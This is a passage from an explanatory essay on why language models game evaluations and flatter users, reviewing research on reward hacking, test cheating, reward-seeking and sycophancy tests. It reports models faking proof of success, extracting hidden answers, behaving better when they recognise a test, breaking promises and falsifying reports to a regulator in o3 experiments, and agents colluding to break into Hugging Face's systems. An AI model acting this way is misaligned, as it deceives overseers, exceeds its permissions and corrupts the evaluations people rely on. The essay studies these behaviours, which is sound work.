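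The example also doesn't explain where the first 2% comes from, and training cannot reinforce a trick that the model never tries. One possible source is text about the tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four small models on documents describing the testing environment, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks without mentioning cheating in the instructions. All four began to cheat. In a separate experiment, instructions that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

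Carelessly built training tasks are another possible source of cheating. Developers often make a task by restoring a software project to a point before someone fixed a bug. If they forget to remove the later history, the model can find the fix there. Gui believes current models learned to look for answers from such tasks. He observed that they usually began with honest work and searched for the fix only after getting stuck, which is when honest work is least likely to pass. He did not see how the companies trained these models, so he inferred this explanation from their behaviour.

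Gaming can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero describes a system that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. It partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Recognising the hospital improved its results on the training data, but no one had planned this and the system had not broken any rule.

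### Is gaming inevitable?

Better tests would presumably reduce cheating, but Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no realistic evaluation can end it. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. A piece of work has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI has a limited amount of effort to divide. Let w be how much a quality matters to the principal, r how much it counts in the score, and λ how far the score drives the AI's behaviour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The weight that the AI in effect gives to each quality is then:

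measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

An unmeasured quality gets less weight relative to its importance than any measured one. Wang and Huang prove that the AI will therefore put too little effort into unmeasured qualities. They call this an equilibrium because no other division of effort would do better under these weights.

Suppose a programmer cares equally that code works and that it is readable, but the tests check only whether it works. If w and r are 1 and λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 for working code and 0.5 for readable code. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the AI spends 80% of its effort on making the code work, while the programmer would want 50%. Yet the total value of the code is only about 5% lower than it could be. With λ at 0.9, almost all of the effort goes into making the code work, and the loss is about 23%.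 The proof shows that some loss will occur, but the loss may be small.

The proof also needs more than its stated assumption that the evaluation has fewer measures than the work has qualities. It requires that something valuable has no effect on the score. A single score that added up both qualities with the right weights would be only one measure, yet it would lead to the ideal 50–50 split. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single number can steer an AI in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. Most software tests do leave out something valuable, since they rarely check whether code is readable, but a better evaluation could include it.

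Another assumption is that λ is above zero. Wang and Huang defend this by saying that alignment training could not work on an AI that ignored its evaluations. That is a good reason to think a model responds to scores during training, but it does not show that the finished model must keep trying to score well. A model that had learned to care about readable code, or to write it out of habit, might keep writing it whether or not anyone checked.

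Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse without limit as AI systems gain more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so evaluators fall behind. The share of qualities that evaluators check plausibly shrinks, but whether the harm keeps growing depends on how strongly training rewards the few qualities it measures. In the example above, λ is 0.5 and the score covers half of the qualities. If it covered only 1% of them, with nothing else changed, the loss would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, because so few qualities would attract extra effort. If the score kept the same total weight and concentrated it on that 1%, the loss would rise to about 71%.

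Even where the proof holds, it predicts neglect, as with the hospitals' readmissions, rather than fraud, as with the fake bank accounts. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable AI systems will start to weaken the evaluation itself. The 2% example explains faked passes better, since it requires only an occasional successful cheat that the grader misses.

### How often models cheat

In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, mainly assessed whether such models could run themselves without permission, but it also covered cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to. A commentary, *Frontier AI models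 are already misbehaving*, says 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One model faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the app worked.

METR was not fully independent. Any company could have left the study without public notice, and METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. If this biased the report, it probably made the models look better than they were.

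Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

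The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The usual rule may also underrate Sol, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Health officials have had the same difficulty. Once hospitals game their targets, neither the government nor the public can tell from a met target whether all is well, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

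Other studies from the summer of 2026 found higher rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating in 57.1% of judgements of the final solutions. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

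These percentages are not directly comparable, because Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of passes, while the *BAITBENCH* figures are shares of all judged solutions. In the worked example, the first model cheats in 2% of its attempts but 29% of its passes. Researchers also choose tasks where they expect cheating, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. On ordinary use, Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. It found both often, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions flagrant or highly consequential.

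### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. The software company Cursor reported that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, the set of coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, showed the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. A third study, *SpecBench*, found less cheating among more capable models.

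These results may be compatible, because ability can affect cheating in both directions. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat and training has less cheating to reinforce. But it is also better at finding ways to cheat, and people give it harder tasks. Rogero cites research in which models that behaved honestly on standard tasks began cheating on harder versions. More capable models could therefore cheat less than weaker ones on a fixed set of tasks, even if they cheated just as often on the hardest work each model was given.

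The evidence is clearer that cheating has become more sophisticated. The boat-racing program went round in circles, but in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

The newest models from the leading companies seem to cheat less. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In December the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The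 seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, though. One of its examples is a model that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using, which looks more like carelessness than an attempt to fool a grader.

A lower cheating rate could mean that a model has become more honest or that it has become better at recognising tests. METR warned in its report on Sol that much cleaner behaviour in future models might be more concerning, because they might have learned to avoid detection. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some tentative evidence for this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a set of tests, compared with about 30% for the next best model. In one environment that offered an obvious chance to cheat, it did so in 34% of runs.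 When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

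## Whether an AI has a motive to flatter or cheat

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when a line in its instructions said it was taking a test of AI behaviour. If a bank clerk stole less when told he was being tested, we would assume that he wanted the money and was afraid of getting caught. A courtier wants favour and an embezzler wants money, which makes both fairly predictable, but it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything.

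### Three accounts

The model may flatter only because it copied the habit from text, just as it learned to end a letter with "Yours sincerely". Evidence that models are already quite sycophantic before anyone scores their answers fits this explanation well.

Training may also have selected a disposition that has no goal behind it. Flowers do not want bees to visit, but those that attracted more bees left more seeds, so such flowers became common. Similarly, training can reinforce a habit that scores well even if the model has no information about the score.

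The explanation most like human ambition is that the model has learned to aim for a high score by predicting what its grader will reward and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this "reward-seeking".

All three accounts usually predict the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what users want. Their predictions differ when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or when the model learns something new about the grader.

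| Account | If the user and the grader disagree | If the model learns that the grader's taste has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | The model does what people in similar texts usually do | No change |
| Selected disposition | The model does what scored well in training, even if nobody wants it now | No change until further training |
| Learned aim | The model does what it expects the grader to reward | The model changes its behaviour straight away |

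Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training reasoned that it should ignore the user, and answered 4. Neither politeness nor a habit of following instructions would produce that answer. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it is evidence that such behaviour happens, but not of how often.

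The accounts are compatible. Text may supply the first examples of a behaviour, which training then strengthens. The behaviours that training can strengthen include working out what the grader wants.

### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. The increase continued in later models, which also often mentioned gremlins, raccoons, trolls and pigeons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage this playful style also favoured answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI checked, answers mentioning goblins or gremlins scored higher on that reward than other answers to the same problems.

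OpenAI rewarded goblin mentions only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet during training they increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Nobody would predict this from a human motive. A courtier who noticed that the king laughed at goblin jokes might tell them to the king, but not to his own blacksmith. Similarly, a model that aimed at the reward would have had no reason to mention goblins where they earned no reward, so this looks like a selected disposition.

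Most mentions of goblins did occur where OpenAI had rewarded them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Copying probably helped spread the rest, since OpenAI found many goblins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

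### Which traits spread

Biologists have a formula for this kind of change, the Price equation. Suppose that a round of training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by some weight, which is larger for answers that score well. Leaving aside changes that have other causes, the frequency of any trait then changes by:

change in frequency = Cov(trait, weight) / average weight

Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with the trait tend to get larger weights. Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin, and a round of training gives those answers a weight of 1.2 and all others a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.00198 and the average weight is 1.002, so the share of answers that mention a goblin rises by about 0.2 points, to 1.2%. After 20 such rounds, it would be 28%.

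The condition that Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy is a case of the Price equation, with agreement as the trait. The equation has no term for the model's motives, and it doesn't require the trait to cause the higher score. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a very simple artificial decision-maker and tracked a trait that merely tended to accompany good actions. The trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones, and the Price equation matched these changes very closely.

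In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which describes a framework for measuring these pressures called Trait Selection Decomposition. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework breaks down the change in a trait during reinforcement learning into the training pressures behind it. The team hopes developers can use it to find which pressure makes a bad trait more common and remove that pressure, as OpenAI did when it dropped the reward that favoured goblins. They also hope researchers can use measurements to settle some questions that they now mostly argue about.

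One such question is whether training selects for an aim or only for a collection of tricks. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick such as copying a stored answer works on only one kind of task, but considering what the grader checks can help on every kind.

A made-up example shows why variety in training tasks could matter so much. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a local trick as to reason about the grader, and each successful round of practice multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, both strategies have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the same 100 rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, then each trick gets ten rounds of practice while reasoning about the grader gets all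 100. Reasoning about the grader then ends up about five times as likely as the trick on any given task.

In the toy model, too, a large enough variety of tasks could make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start. Real training is messier, because reasoning about a grader takes effort and can go wrong, and some tricks work on many tasks. But if the argument is right, developers who train models on an ever wider range of tasks are moving them from habits towards something more like a motive.

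### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

To find out whether this had happened to a real model, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. A "belief" here is just information that the model has absorbed and can act on. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles, that presented a false claim about the grader as a known fact. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

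The first claims were about trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. Neither choice is better, so a model has little reason to favor one except to please someone. The documents attributed preferences to the automatic grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law called the Digital Code Clarity Act, which served as a control because the model was unlikely to care about it.

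Early attempts used one party at a time and failed for an interesting reason. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it absorbed documents about the European law, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it complied. A model that switches to the grader's favourite style might likewise be guessing that users want it too. So they set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is then:

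gap = (rate of double marks if the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate if users want them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy used double marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. Most of the comparisons used log-odds instead of percentage points for the gap.

They first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It did less well on three other sets of tasks with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on them. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had only partly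 worked.

Then they applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to build capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so o3 was not simply becoming more obedient or better at remembering documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

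Quotation marks are a trivial matter, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test using honesty instead. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but cannot finish the job without it. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set taught that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing at all costs. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

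| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was either more or less honest than the other version, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Training had raised the gap between these two cases from 16 points to 78. The late version also broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had learned from any documents, as though it already assumed that the grader cared only about finishing. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

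These results fit a learned aim much better than a fixed habit, because a habit of breaking promises would not depend on the grader's wishes. They also suggest that learning to cheat can produce such an aim. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to pass by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned editing tests, yet on one of the style choices the trained model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

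Still, reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. And a reward-seeker will behave well if it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This may mean that Olmo's training never produced a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model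 is hard to interpret.

Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 became more inclined to echo users' opinions during reinforcement learning. If the negative result is right, the model became more sycophantic without becoming keener to please its grader, which suggests a habit or a selected disposition. The two studies used very different tests, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

### Who the patron is

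Mardonius flattered the man in front of him, but a chatbot that praises a user's poem may be serving someone who is not in the conversation. In that case it is like a shop assistant who is polite to every customer because any of them could be an inspector from head office. Customers benefit only while head office values politeness. A reward-seeking model would stop praising poems if it came to expect that its grader preferred criticism, however much the user wanted praise.

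The absent patron need not be a person. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, agrees that the grader in a model's reasoning cannot be identified with any actual human. In coding tasks, models sometimes search for an actual grading program. A model can also be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading.

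This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Both models did what the user wanted, but possibly not for the user's sake. Training against misconduct has the same problem, since it may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader now penalises.

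It is uncertain how far this applies to flattery. Højmark and colleagues tested programming tasks, where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning and the prompt often gives clues about the grader. They suggest that the same model might please users out of habit in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. When users' ratings feed into training, the user is partly the grader, so the distinction matters less.

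### Agents that gave up their own score

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to explain with any of these accounts. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skills, and each was meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Nearly all were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

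Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They still aimed for a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their assignment. This looks like the learned aim of scoring well, pursued to an extreme, but the agents were partly trying to fool a check that did not exist. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the answers.

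Some agents then ran experiments that were likely to make their own task fail, because the results would help the others. An embezzler would not do this, and neither would an agent that wanted only a high score for itself. One agent reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it would never see the benefit after it had finished but that helping would be altruistic. An investigator who asked what such an agent stood to gain would not find a personal benefit.

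Part of the explanation may be that the agents often gave up little by making the sacrifice. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others that had little of their working budget left. They told one recruit that its attempt was already spoiled, so it had no score to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment eventually prepared to run it, but withdrew minutes before handing in its work because it decided the danger to its own task was too great. This is ordinary self-interest, which doesn't explain why other agents went ahead when they had something to lose.

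A disposition to cooperate, selected by training, could explain those cases. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, though METR did not investigate this. The training would have to reward the group's success. If it scored each attempt separately, an agent that failed its task to help others would make such help less likely in future. The agents could also have copied the behavior from human writing, which is full of people who make sacrifices for their comrades. They did sound like people, and one reacted to discovering the others with "OH MY GOD!"

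The agents may also have been aiming at a high score after all, but without drawing a firm line between their own score and another copy's. Human self-interest depends on a person having one body and one future. A model copy that is about to shut down has neither in the usual sense, and thousands of other copies have the same training and much the same task. This is speculation, and the agent that withdrew to protect its own task is evidence against it.

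METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts weakens its evidence for the agents' reasons. The investigators used Sol because they had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Some of the apparent altruism may therefore be Sol's interpretation. The report also gives no count of the agents that risked their own tasks.

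### Is it a mistake to talk of motives?

Germani and Spitale would say that all of this starts from a mistake, because language models have no purposes. A courtier feels the lack of favour and can enjoy getting it, but nobody has shown that a model feels anything about its reward. o3 may therefore have produced what its grader rewarded without wanting to please it.

The usual reply is that we can ascribe a motive to something whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess computer, whose opponent does best to assume that it wants to win and will choose good moves, whatever is going on inside. This reply leaves open whether the computer feels anything. It also doesn't shift blame from developers to their models, and such a shift was a large part of Germani and Spitale's concern.

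On this view, ascribing a motive has to be useful. It isn't useful for water, because gravity already predicts everything the water will do. It isn't useful for the goblins either, because anyone who tried to guess what GPT-5.1 wanted would have done worse than someone who checked which answers the reward favoured. It is useful for the late version of o3. The assumption that the model does what it thinks the grader rewards predicts its choice of quotation marks, its broken promises and its falsified reports, which a list of habits would have to include separately. It also predicts that all three will change when the model's information about the grader changes.

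Even there, the motive may be narrower than a human one. We expect someone who steals for money at work to care about money at home too, but Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks and do not assume it extends further. Their test also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because the second kind would then have no reason to keep pleasing it.

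A more serious difficulty is that a motive predicts behaviour only in combination with beliefs. If a model sides with the grader, we can say that it wanted a high score, but if it sides with the user, we can say the same by adding that it suspected a test. Because this explanation fits either result, it can't predict which one we will see. Højmark and colleagues avoid this by planting the belief themselves, so that they know roughly what the model thinks the grader wants before they see what it does. They are unsure how long this will work, because a more capable model might notice that the belief was planted and hide its reaction.

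## Hiding or reversing one's opinion to test an adviser

A ruler who cannot tell what an adviser wants can hide his own opinion, so that a flatterer has nothing to echo, or pretend to change it and see whether the adviser changes too. Ancient writers in China and Greece recommended these techniques against courtiers, and researchers have now tried close equivalents on language models.

### Han Feizi and Plutarch

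Han Feizi was a prince of the Chinese state of Han in the third century BC. His own king ignored his written advice, but the king of Qin, who later unified China, admired it, as the translator Burton Watson recounts in *Han Feizi*. Han Feizi wrote that "the ruler must not reveal his desires", because if he did, his ministers would put on whatever mask pleased him. Another chapter, *The Two Handles*, gives examples. The king of Yue admired bravery, and many of his subjects defied death. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and his state filled with people who half-starved themselves.

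By this standard, Xerxes made a basic mistake when he announced the invasion of Greece before asking his nobles what they thought of it.

A ruler who hides his opinion keeps ministers from echoing it, but he still does not know whose advice is good. Han Feizi therefore wanted him to note what each minister proposed and compare it with the result before rewarding or punishing anyone. He also told the ruler not to let ministers talk to each other, presumably because they could pool their guesses about what he wanted.

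More than three centuries later, the Greek writer Plutarch warned in "How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend" against the skilled flatterers who win the confidence of great men. He had no use for a friend who nodded whenever he did, because his shadow did it better. To detect such flatterers, he advised pretending to change your opinions. If you criticise one of your friends, the flatterer will say he has long disliked the man, but if you praise the same friend at your next meeting, the flatterer will share your pleasure and say he believes in him.

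He also describes a ruler who ran this test by accident. When Dionysius of Syracuse became passionate about philosophy under Plato's influence, so many men took up geometry that the dust from their diagrams filled the palace. Then Dionysius fell out with Plato and went back to wine and women, and his court lost interest in philosophy too.

The test is less reliable in an ordinary friendship. A flatterer remembers what he said last week and may notice the trick. An honest friend may also change his answer, either because he has changed his mind for his own reasons or because he assumes you have learned something new. Plutarch also warned of flatterers who imitate frankness, much as cooks add something bitter to a sweet dish, by criticising you only in ways you enjoy.

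### How people adjust to an audience

Experimental evidence supports Han Feizi's advice. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four American political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the experimenter described as liberal, described as conservative, or gave no information about.

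Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion, and the other half afterwards. In the table, opinions run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. Complexity, also scored from 1 to 7, measures how far someone's written thoughts recognised and connected different sides of an issue.

| Expected listener | Opinion (thoughts first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Opinion (opinion first) | Complexity (opinion first) |
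|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts first, opinions shifted towards the listener's, whether the listener was liberal or conservative. People who did not know the listener's views gave opinions close to those of the anonymous group. They also showed the most complex thinking, apparently because they tried to anticipate objections from any direction.

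Both effects disappeared when people stated an opinion first. The shift towards a listener's views seems to require time to imagine them, though Tetlock and colleagues had thought it might be automatic. People who had already stated a position and expected to defend it thought less flexibly than the anonymous group, even if they did not know the listener's views. A ruler who hides his opinion should therefore also give his advisers time to think before he asks for theirs.

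These participants had much less at stake than a courtier because the listener was a stranger with no power over them. Also, more complex thinking is not always more accurate.

### Hiding an opinion from a model

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tried something close to Han Feizi's advice on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements. Some were flat assertions, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the belief to "the user". Half of the statements denied the claim. Together with the original questions, this made 440 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times.

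Two models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, mostly between a flat statement and a belief, with little further increase for a conviction. Most of the sycophancy was mild, with a median score of 1 and a maximum of 11.

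Dubois and colleagues then compared ways of reducing sycophancy when the user makes a claim. The table gives their estimates on a log-odds scale, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

| What the answering model received | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The user's claim | 1.13 |
| The claim, with an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| The claim, with an instruction to rephrase it as a question first | 0.16 |
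| Only a question, which another model had written from the claim | −0.55 |

The last method worked best. It is also the closest to Han Feizi's, because the answering model never sees what the user thinks. Telling the model not to be sycophantic is more like a king announcing his opinion and then telling everyone to ignore it. That helped, but less than either kind of rephrasing.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between questions and claims. The graders looked for behaviours such as excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement, which are hard to display when the user has not expressed a view. A model could therefore give the same verdict in both cases and be scored as sycophantic in only one. The topics also had no clearly correct answers, as *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's public summary of the work, acknowledges. To find out whether a user's opinion changes the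 verdict itself, a researcher has to reverse the opinion and ask again.

### Plutarch's test as a formula

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested six models by reversing the user's stated opinion. One of their sources is an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer asks this about sharing too many wedding photos. The researchers gave a model the post with an added sentence in which the user is certain that the writer was in the wrong, then gave it the same post with a sentence in which the user is certain of the opposite. The model had to answer each time with a single verdict. Neither sentence contains any evidence, so a change of verdict can only be a response to the user's opinion.

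They repeated this for 500 posts and calculated a score:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(A | user favours A) + τ) / (P(A | user rejects A) + τ) ]

Here A is the verdict "in the wrong", one of the two possible verdicts, and P is the share of posts on which the model gives it. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. Suppose a model blames the writer in 300 of the 500 posts when the user does, and in 150 when the user does not. The shares are 0.6 and 0.3, so the ratio is 2 and S is 0.30. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score 0, and one that tended to contradict the user would score below 0.

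On these quarrels, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, so Sonnet was about 1.3 times as likely to blame the writer when the user did, and Mistral about 3.3 times as likely. The models were usually easier to sway when choosing the better of two answers to a question. Mistral's average on that task was 1.35, a ratio of about 22.

That last figure exaggerates the difference, because one kind of prompt gave Mistral a score of 5.97. The formula produces this number if the model chose answer A about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user rejected it, leaving only τ in the denominator. A single contrary answer among the 500 would have cut the score to about 2.7. The score also depends on which verdict counts as A. In the worked example, the share of "not in the wrong" verdicts rises from 40% to 70% when the user favours that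 verdict, so counting it as A gives an S of 0.24 instead of 0.30. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact ranking of the models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite fault on debate questions. Its average score was −0.35 when the user expressed certainty, so it was less than half as likely to say yes if the user was sure the answer was yes. A king can also expose an adviser who contradicts him to seem independent by reversing his stated opinion, because that adviser's answer still depends on the king's.

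Bhalla and Gligorić also found a way for models to apply the test to themselves, using ten worked examples in the prompt. In each example, the reasoning identifies what the user suggests, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, and then sets the user's view aside before deciding. This brought S close to zero for most models, but Gemma 3 still followed confident users to some extent, and Haiku contradicted them even more. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

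### Asking a fresh copy

Reversing one's stated opinion is a cleaner test on a model than on a courtier because the experimenter can present the opposite opinions to separate copies of the model. Neither copy has seen the other's prompt or answer, so the second answer can't be an attempt to stay consistent with the first, and the model can't have learned anything in between. Christian and Mazor (2026) point out in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that this can expose bias in a single decision. With people, a researcher can usually show bias only across many decisions, because nobody can find out what a particular judge would have decided without knowing a particular fact.

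The study used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over washing up, with a full account from each side. The model always saw both accounts, and only their order and which one the user labelled "my side" changed. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a model from 1% support for one side to 99%. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, shifted even further and favoured the user in all 60 disputes.

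Telling the models to disregard this information worked badly. GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic. In a separate test with decisions such as loan applications, Christian and Mazor asked the models to estimate what they would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. These estimates were further from the decisions the models actually made blind than the models' ordinary answers were. People similarly cannot accurately recall how a question looked before they knew the answer.

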